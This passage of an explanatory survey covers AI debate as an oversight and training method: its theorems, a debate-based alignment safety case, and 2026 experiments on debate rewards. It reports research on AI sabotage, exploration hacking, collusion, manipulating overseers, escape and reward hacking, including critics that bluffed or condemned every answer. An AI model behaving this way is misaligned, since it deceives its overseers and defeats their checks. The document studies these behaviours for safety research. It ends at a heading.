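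Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 papers must not support it, so choosing one of the 66 at random exposes a false answer at least about 26% of the time. If an argument splits three times and each random choice has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false answer (ρ = 4), each debate catches a liar with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. An honest proposer that knows the answers never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie. Three hundred debates would catch a liar more than 99% of the time, whereas checking every branch would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements.

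The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average as the earlier one did. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to adapt its honest play to what the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and this is provably close to the limit. Any protocol that only puts questions to people needs a number of human judgements at least proportional to ρ^*d*, even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument. If all ten subclaims at each split must be true, ρ is 10 and debate saves almost no work compared with checking everything. If the disputed step could be anywhere in a long chain, no protocol of this kind can find it with few human judgements.

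The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, as all earlier theory of debate had done. Li and colleagues therefore think further progress requires relaxing this assumption. They doubt that anyone could read human judgement like computer code, but a weaker assumption about how it works might be enough. They also wonder whether a protocol could make more use of the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer.

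### How little the judge has to read

The judge has to do much less work if the debaters can always find a flaw. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) assume all-powerful debaters, as in the 2018 paper, and ask how many bits the judge has to read. They call the smallest number that suffices for a problem its debate query complexity.

Suppose a computation consists of 1,048,576 simple logical operations. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the critic names one result it says is wrong. Naming it takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads 23 bits: those 20, one for the disputed result, and two for the values it depends on. In general, the judge needs at most log₂(number of operations) + 3 bits, so doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

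Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main result is that, for every problem an efficient debate can settle in principle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They also show that the judge can't manage with many fewer. A judge that reads 20 bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, can be influenced by only about a million different bits, so it has to read more if the answer depends on every bit of a longer input.

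Proving a stronger lower bound on the number of bits the judge must read would be difficult. A proof that a problem in NP requires at least log₂*n* + 6 bits, where *n* is the length of the input, would imply that solving the problem takes at least 8*n* logical operations. The best lower bound of this kind cited in the paper is about 5*n*.

The paper's title is about saving the judge's time, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. Anyone can check one logical operation in a few seconds, while an expert might need an afternoon to check a single disputed step in the caffeine review. The result also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes a critic with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw.

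### Can training reach the equilibrium?

In *Playing large games with oracles and AI debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how debaters might learn to play well enough for such theorems to apply. Every possible statement in a debate is a move, so if a statement is 1,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves, far too many for a learning method that keeps a score for each.

Chen and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the single best move in every game. If both players' average regret falls towards zero, their combined play approaches a form of equilibrium. The paper assumes that each player has an oracle, a tool that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

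Earlier work had shown that, even with exact best replies, regret in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of moves, which is far too large to be useful when there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves. Adding random noise before looking for the best reply makes the player harder to predict, and regret then grows only with √(*T* ln *N*), where *T* is the number of games and *N* the number of moves. After a million games with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves, average regret would be about 0.03 per game on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. Chen and colleagues extended this to a stricter kind of regret. In small experiments with debating language models, noisy feedback improved the results in some settings.

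This shows that the number of possible statements doesn't necessarily prevent learning. But the theory treats finding a best reply as a single step. Training a language model to debate mostly means getting it to find good replies to its opponent, and the theory doesn't show that ordinary training can do this.

In a small experiment with prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from QuALITY. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, following the advice to let the estimator adapt to the prover. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of becoming honest. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and argue that the models' small size isn't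 the whole explanation.

Guan and Hou's results can't establish this. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, which suggests that the model was too weak for the task. They also trained the estimator on larger models' verdicts about the subclaims, while the theorem assumes that it is trained to beat the prover. The experiment suggests that small models may not learn a simplified version of the game, but it doesn't test the theorem under the conditions it assumes.

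## The UK AI Security Institute and Resolution, 2024–2026: a research programme built on training

The theorems describe what happens once both debaters play well. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to work out what else a developer would have to show before trusting a system trained through debate. Irving joined the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in 2024 and became its chief scientist. He later told 80,000 Hours that policy was his main reason for joining.

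Debate came into the institute's research through its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at the institute had sketched two kinds for AI, one for systems too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks and one for systems that safeguards could contain even if they tried to do harm. Neither would work for a system capable enough to get round the safeguards, so its developer would have to argue that it won't pursue serious harm even though it could.

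In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving outlined such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with existing techniques, and wrote theirs as if the necessary research were finished. They noted what evidence each step would need and what could undermine it, and left a blank box in the diagram where they had no evidence to suggest. The gaps became a research agenda for the institute's new alignment team, which planned to expand research on debate and fund others to do it.

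*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from the engineering practice they are based on. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases are mostly used to justify a finished system at deployment. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch was meant to influence what researchers build. But Buhl and colleagues did start from a favoured technique, and they worked through only one of the three hazards they listed.

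### A research agent in an offline data centre

The imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, such as how a computer-using assistant should store what it has read. The agent spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They don't ask the agent questions that involve value judgements.

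The main danger is sabotage. The agent might fake data, set up misleading experiments or hide a bug in its code, and the company might then build its next system on the false result.

To prevent this, the developers train the agent through prover-estimator debate, with a model of human judgement as the judge. The debates continue after deployment. They cover the agent's individual actions as well as its answers, and the developers keep retraining the agent on the verdicts. A version of the model trained for this purpose also debates the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

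Suppose a single debate misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, five debates will all miss it only about 0.03% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the judge misses the flaw because of a weakness that persists across debates.

### The four claims

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | A proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent isn't holding back | Nobody knows how to show that the agent isn't holding back |
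| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof that debate approximates a much more thorough check, and tests of human judgement and of the model that imitates it | People may make systematic errors, and small errors may change the answer |
| The agent stays about as accurate during deployment | Evidence that retraining is frequent and correctly set up | Retraining comes too late if one mistake can be disastrous |
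| The remaining mistakes can't add up to an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation of how many bad actions the agent is likely to take | The agent might persuade people to change the set-up or tamper with it |

A plateau in the agent's reward isn't enough to establish the first claim, because the reward curve could look the same in several cases. Training may have reached the equilibrium at which honesty is the best strategy, or it may have got stuck somewhere worse. The agent may also be exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater able to raise a decisive objection might withhold it to keep people from learning about it.

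Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up much reward. They suggest that developers could sample many attempts from a model they trust and estimate how much better the agent could be doing. Developers could also freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that it had not been holding back. Other ideas involve examining the model's internal workings. None of these methods was ready to use in 2025.

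They like this approach because developers wouldn't have to define scheming or detect it directly, but only ask whether a different strategy would have scored higher. This helps only if the score rewards the right behaviour, which the second claim addresses.

Because there is no answer key for the agent's hardest questions, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with the much longer process it is meant to speed up, in which a simulated person rules on every possible line of argument. The developer has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as the full process, and that the full process would give correct answers. The theorems on prover-estimator debate address the first requirement for questions with stable arguments.

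Even the full process could be wrong for several reasons. A good researcher may sense that a project will fail without being able to prove it step by step. A debater may also use one word in two senses, as happened with "the iceberg" at OpenAI. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which catches this trick. Human judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but their shared biases won't. Developers could look for biases by holding trial debates in mathematics, where they know the answers, though people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well.

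### Why the argument depends on training

An inference-time debate between existing models could not support this safety case. A single debate follows one line of argument, and its result is evidence about the other lines only if both debaters chose their moves well. The developer has to train models to debate this well.

Training also has to get close to equilibrium. The proof's limit on the agent's error rate does not apply if training stops early or settles on poor play.

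Finally, training has to continue during deployment. The agent will meet new kinds of questions, and it may have behaved well earlier only because it was in training. If the developers keep rewarding it in the same way, it keeps the same incentive to be honest.

### How many mistakes are acceptable

The argument allows some mistakes, provided that no small group of them can do much damage. Suppose *c* is the most harm one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions between retrainings, *T* is the total number of decisions and *ε* is the share of mistakes that remains after debate training. Leaving out constant factors, the total harm compared with an aligned system is at most about

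*ck*√*T* + *cεT*.

The first term is the possible harm while the system adapts to new conditions, and the second is the possible harm from mistakes that debate never corrects. If *c* = 1, *k* = 10 and *ε* = 1%, the terms are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 decisions, and 100,000 and 1,000,000 after 100 million. In a long deployment, most of the possible harm comes from uncorrected mistakes, so the quality of the reward matters more than the speed of retraining.

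Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each remaining mistake is as harmful as a very capable saboteur could make it. They then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. For example, an agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run, 1% of them bad, takes 20 bad actions on average. If sabotage needs 200, that leaves a comfortable margin.

But an average of 1% could mean that the agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs and sabotages everything in the hundredth. Frequent retraining defends against this. If developers retrain after every 100 actions and debate catches the bad ones, the agent can take only about 100 bad actions before training starts to correct it. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over many runs. Copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do.

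The sketch doesn't work where a single action could be catastrophic, and it doesn't cover extremely superhuman systems. The copy that talks to developers would need a separate argument, since it might manipulate or blackmail them. Buhl and colleagues list malicious code and escape from the data centre as hazards but don't analyse them. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, so a paper could pass even if its true statements left a misleading impression.

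They chose the easier setting partly because early systems might do useful alignment research there before anyone has to deal with more dangerous ones. They also hoped to extend the method by having the agent propose many actions and having those actions checked before it carries any out.

### Objections to the sketch

The most damaging objection from readers of the online version of the sketch is that the exploration guarantee assumes away much of the original problem. One commenter imagined an AI that secretly knows a password. If the password is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so training would almost never find the right one by chance, even though a judge could check it instantly. A method that reliably made the AI reveal the password would have to make it share anything people can verify, which the commenter thought was nearly as hard as alignment.

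The same commenter expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers might never see the levelling-off the argument relies on. These objections are strong against a guarantee that covers every case, but weaker against a limited argument about a particular system. The commenter thought ordinary methods could probably handle some exploration hacking at some levels of capability.

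Another reader worried that the debaters would ask judges questions unlike any they had considered. People deal with such questions through philosophy, which is slow and often goes wrong. Irving broadly agreed and suggested looking for rules under which a debate reports uncertainty when its questions differ too much from those that people usually judge well. He developed the idea in a post on systematic human errors later in May 2025. He accepted that debate could not compete with less cautious methods if too many important questions were of this kind.

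Irving pointed out that Newton's theory of physics is wrong but still works for a wide range of problems. The reader objected that relying on it for every physics question would be disastrous, especially if an adversary could exploit its errors. Irving replied that physicists found signs of the theory's limits long before they had a replacement. In the same way, a debate might show that a human theory doesn't apply to a question, even if the judge could never follow the AI's better theory. The AI would then be less useful but still safe. The reader was not reassured, and thought that decision theory, the study of rational choice, was far more confused than the analogy implied. Irving's reply works only if debaters can recognise the limits of human judgement more easily than they can overcome them.

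A third commenter expected the AI to persuade someone to let it out, and thought that two superhuman debaters would compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. One of the sketch's authors replied that the claim about remaining mistakes was the weakest of the four, and that the sketch had not emphasised enough the risk of the set-up breaking down. The author was unsure whether honesty would win, but thought that breaking a debate into small claims should help, because a debater can lose on one manipulative claim and can't hide it among many others.

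The debaters might also collude. The reply was that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out, so an exploration guarantee would be evidence against collusion. This makes the argument depend even more on an exploration guarantee, which no existing technique can provide.

### From the institute to Resolution

The institute's alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme to support outside research. Its research areas included cognitive science. Irving wanted more debate experiments with people and more datasets for studying obfuscated arguments. He described the team's approach as a bet on bringing more researchers into the field.

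In 2026 Irving left the institute and co-founded a nonprofit research organisation. He told 80,000 Hours that he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. His reasons for starting a new organisation were separate and concerned how to do alignment research quickly.

The organisation launched as Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving announced that it would become Resolution, because a friend had recently started a company called Sequent. Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the institute's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers were to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. In its launch announcement, the organisation said it planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million.

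Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organisations first spoke. Resolution will spend some of the money on computing for automated reasoning and small or medium-sized experiments, but plans no large training runs.

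It is unclear how much debate research continues at the institute. Two of the sketch's four authors have moved to Resolution, whose launch announcement does not specify which projects remained at the institute. When asked about the institute's future, Irving mentioned testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards research and policy advice, but not debate. He was describing where the institute could make the most difference, so the omission is not evidence that the work has stopped.

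Debate was the basis of the 2025 sketch, but at Resolution it is one method within scalable oversight, which is one of several research areas. The founders think each area could fail and hope that a few will succeed.

### The case for theory and automation

Irving doubts that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to systems much more capable than people. He says he and Dario Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, while Irving expected something to change beyond human level. As an example, he cites DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, which the team had trained fairly successfully to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

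Irving's interviewer at 80,000 Hours objected that more capable models might generalise better. Irving thought this was possible but didn't want to rely on it. He also pointed out that current models can manage only a few turns of debate before their reasoning breaks down, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments on these models may therefore miss problems that appear only in long debates. Researchers can describe much stronger debaters mathematically before anyone builds them.

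Resolution aims to prove that a training method would lead to a tolerably low rate of unsafe behaviour under certain assumptions, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. For debate, this approach means finding out whether training can reach the honest equilibrium. The founders say debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. They hope Timaeus's work on learning will help with this, while research on debate helps decide what behaviour to train for.

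Resolution expects AI systems to do much of the research. When it launched, coding agents could run experiments, and AI had recently disproved Paul Erdős's well-known conjecture about distances between points. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Researchers could then use proofs to discard bad ideas and experiments to test whether the rest apply to real models.

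A correct proof about debate can still fail to apply to real research questions, because it may assume stable arguments or unbiased judges, and a computer can't confirm that these assumptions hold in practice. The founders accept that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems can't yet judge which theorems are worth proving as well as the best researchers can. They are not confident that automation will succeed in time.

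Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and the forum user gustaf (2026) published a written version, *Transcript*. They began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that today's institutions, and any that closely resemble them, cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

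This objection applies to the whole enterprise, since a sound theory of debate would not be enough if no existing institution could use it properly. Resolution's plans partly allow for that possibility. Its founders would count a clear demonstration that alignment is difficult as a useful result, and they stayed outside the AI companies in part to be able to publicise one. Irving also thinks that AI development should already have slowed down. He told 80,000 Hours that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies racing each other would struggle to adopt them. He thinks even a little government pressure could make the difference.

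## Reinforcement learning on debates, 2026

Four teams published experiments in 2026 on how well a debate's verdict works as a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the reward's accuracy without training anything. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that worked with Jacob Pfau, used best-of-N to imitate training. Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Pfau trained debaters by reinforcement learning, as did a team at Google DeepMind.

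In all four studies, the proposer writes its own answer and the judge sees the whole problem, unlike in earlier training runs such as those in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

### Why train on verdicts?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but it can't easily check whether code is maintainable or a research plan is sensible. In the blog post about their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues say they expect developers to use existing models to score the next generation on such tasks. But convincing a model judge is often easier than doing the task well. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents it, and they hope a critic that improves along with the proposer can do so.

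They warn that a coding agent that keeps earning rewards by tampering with tests, a form of reward hacking, may learn a general willingness to get round its users' intentions. They therefore care more about preventing supervision mistakes throughout training than about debating special datasets on honesty or deception. People would design the debate rules and audit the results, but would not judge individual answers.

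Wells and colleagues wanted to train honest automated researchers, because AI systems may soon do the research that determines how well developers can align later systems. They also thought many AI safety researchers had heard of AI debate but hadn't realised that the 2018 proposal was about training. Arcadia Alignment said it was worried that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to check.

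### When a critic improves the reward

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer solves a problem and the critic decides whether to agree with the solution. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were competition programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and, in a June update, difficult mathematics.

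A judge that accepts everything can look accurate when most solutions are right, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. The F1 score for right solutions combines precision (how many of the solutions the judge accepts are right) with recall (how many of the right solutions it accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is about 0.76 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

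The table gives the macro-F1 scores that Elasky and colleagues reported in June for the judge when it saw the solution alone, the full consultancy or the full debate.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
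| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy. Debate also beat the judge that saw only the solution in just four of those five. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the proposer's speeches made the judge perform worse, and the critic only reversed that decline.

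For the three pairings that benefited in the original May paper, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat its mistake.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the critic said. The May paper covers only five pairings, so this explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis.

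Even the better judges depended heavily on the critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop may be due to harder questions, but in June Elasky and colleagues thought the judge was probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it. This does little harm while the critic is trying to be right, but a critic trained to win could exploit it.

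Julian Michael raised this difference in the comments, writing that a critic free to agree with the proposer is more like a "scaffolded grader" than an opponent. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky replied that plain accuracy had also risen in all five successful rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, but agreed that the debates were not adversarial. The team hoped to train models in a zero-sum game and also in a game where debaters who agree earn nothing, or both lose if they are wrong.

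Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdict on the successful pairings in the May paper. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed 94–99% of the time with one that read the whole debate. A single critique would therefore provide a similar reward with less compute, at least while nobody is training the critic to win.

### Selecting arguments for both debaters

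Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to optimise each debater separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. After reading each debate, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The 28 questions covered competition programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

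With this pool of arguments, the team could calculate the effect of more or less selection without generating anything new. If the judge's scores rank 50 solutions from worst (1) to best (50), best-of-*n* picks the solution with rank *r* with probability

(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

For best-of-10, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random choice. The same process selects the critic's arguments, but favours those that lower the judge's score most.

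An invented example shows what a stronger critic might add:

| | Judge's score after a typical critique | Judge's score after the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right solution | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A proposer does better with the wrong solution when it faces typical critiques, but with the right one when the critic always finds its most damaging argument.

In the experiment, adding an ordinary critic helped, but selecting better critiques did not measurably help further. Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate, a clear case of reward hacking. On the puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the reward hacking on programs and proofs. Adding rebuttals as well improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where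 letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

The team did not conclude that a stronger critic is useless. Heavier selection relies on fewer arguments from the pool, so the estimates are noisiest where the critic should matter most. Better critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually because they contained a counterexample.

One of these questions is how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer guessed a formula from a single example. For a centre with two endpoints, the formula gives 6. A weak critique wrongly confirmed that figure and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, because the first move reaches one endpoint and reaching the other takes four more on average. The formula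 was wrong, but the stronger critique persuaded the judge with faulty arithmetic, which the judge had no room to check because it had to answer in a single word.

A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques and rebuttals made the reward much more reliable. Picking the most damaging ones added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by sampling several critiques without training a critic.

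### A critic that condemns every answer

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model, Qwen3-30B, as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as judge. In the short version of the game, the critic replies once to the proposer's solution. In the longer version, the proposer answers the critique and the critic replies again. For comparison, they also trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another using a program that rewarded each solution that matched the answer key.

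Answer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions reached an accuracy between that of the proposer trained without a critic and that of the one trained on checked answers, as the researchers had expected. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods gave similar results, because this judge already recognised correct solutions almost perfectly.

In the longer game, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language and to save its attack for the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same problem developed more slowly with the stronger judge.

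The proposer could still learn because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those with above-average rewards. Even a judge that rejects most correct solutions can guide this process if it rejects wrong ones at a higher rate.

Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the game, under which the critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution, lost nothing by being dishonest and had the last word. They suggested penalising critics for baseless objections that the proposer could expose, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether such changes would produce a sound game or just one new loophole after another.

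The evidence is preliminary. The researchers ran each set-up once, worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic, and had not yet tested an untrained critic. Carro and colleagues cite the study when they describe debate as a promising training method, but they say that preventing exploitation of the judge remains an open problem.

### DeepMind's training runs

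In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a larger experiment with more capable models and harder problems. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both debaters. They did not train the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used half the problems for training and half for testing.

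They used four set-ups:

| Set-up | What happens before the reward |
|---|---|
| Single player | The proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it. |
| Debate | The critic adds one critique before the ruling. |
| Debate with rebuttal | The proposer also answers the critique. |
| Checked answers | A program compares the proposer's answer with the answer key. There is no judge. |

The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

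The judge sees the debaters' visible arguments but not their private reasoning. Each debater's reward is its share of the judge's votes, minus penalties for breaking the format rules. For each training debate, the program picks one turn at random, generates several alternatives for it, and continues the debate to the end from each one. It then reinforces the alternatives that earned more reward.

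Debate training was slower than single-player training. Only about half of each batch of examples trained the proposer's solutions, and the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable.

### Rising rewards and worse verdicts

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

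(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of correct solutions it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. The invented example below has 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions at both stages.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
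|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Right solutions rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 21 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 24 | 9 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Judge's correlation with the truth | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The proposer's mathematics hasn't improved at all, but its reward has gone up because the judge accepts more wrong solutions.

In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily. Answer accuracy improved at first, then declined. The proposer learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

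With a critic, the correlation stayed steady for much longer, and answer accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Late in training, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts but no longer used most of the tricks from the single-player runs. The critic often correctly pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, though it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

With only a fifth of the problems, training on checked answers led to much worse results on new problems, while training on the judge's verdicts generalised better. Kenton and colleagues infer that fooling a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to cheat on many others, which may explain why hacking spreads so easily.

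### The 45% figure

The paper's headline figure compares the highest accuracy that each method reached on the test problems.

| Training method | Peak answer accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | 72.63% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.74% | 4 |
| Checked answers | 77.30% | 1 |

Training on checked answers serves as an approximate upper limit, because its rewards contain no judging errors. Debate closed

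(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between single-player training and that limit.

The improvement is only about two percentage points, and the 45% figure is imprecise because the gap is small. The upper limit also comes from a single run. If it were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have closed 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

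They consider it more important that debate stayed near its peak. Comparing peaks favours single-player training because it assumes the developer stops at the best moment. A developer without an answer key would see the reward still rising and would probably continue training after accuracy had begun to fall.

### Why accuracy levelled off

Accuracy under debate stopped rising about 40% of the way through training. Win rates couldn't show whether the debaters had stopped learning, because two players who improve together may keep winning equally often. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the proposer and the critic against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer improved until about the 40% mark and the critic until about 25%.

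They found no sign that the debaters were cycling through strategies, with each new one beating the last and then losing to an older one. The debaters' play also remained more informative than that of the much smaller models Guan and Hou trained on prover-estimator debate.

Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stayed below the level reached with checked answers, but a further experiment suggests the judge was the cause. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to teach the critic much, or too hard to change.

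### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. In single-player training, the model learned to hack this judge very quickly. Debate slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, answer accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the standard judge.

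The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, in line with what Elasky and colleagues found for untrained debaters. It probably helped with the weakened judge because it gave the proposer a chance to correct the critic's false claims. Without a rebuttal, the critic often bluffed, for example by misrepresenting what the proposer had written, and the judge usually believed it. When it could reply, the proposer also became accusatory and relied on emphatic formatting, though the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call the extra turn a tentative success but say they hadn't hoped for this behaviour from either debater.

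In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy was very low at first, but training raised it to about the usual peak, apparently because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending an error. This happened even when they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, although the judge's verdicts were then less reliable.

They describe this as a mild test, since disobeying an instruction is much easier than giving up a goal acquired in earlier training. The reward also overrode good instructions. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did because conceding earned less reward.

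### Word limits on the critic

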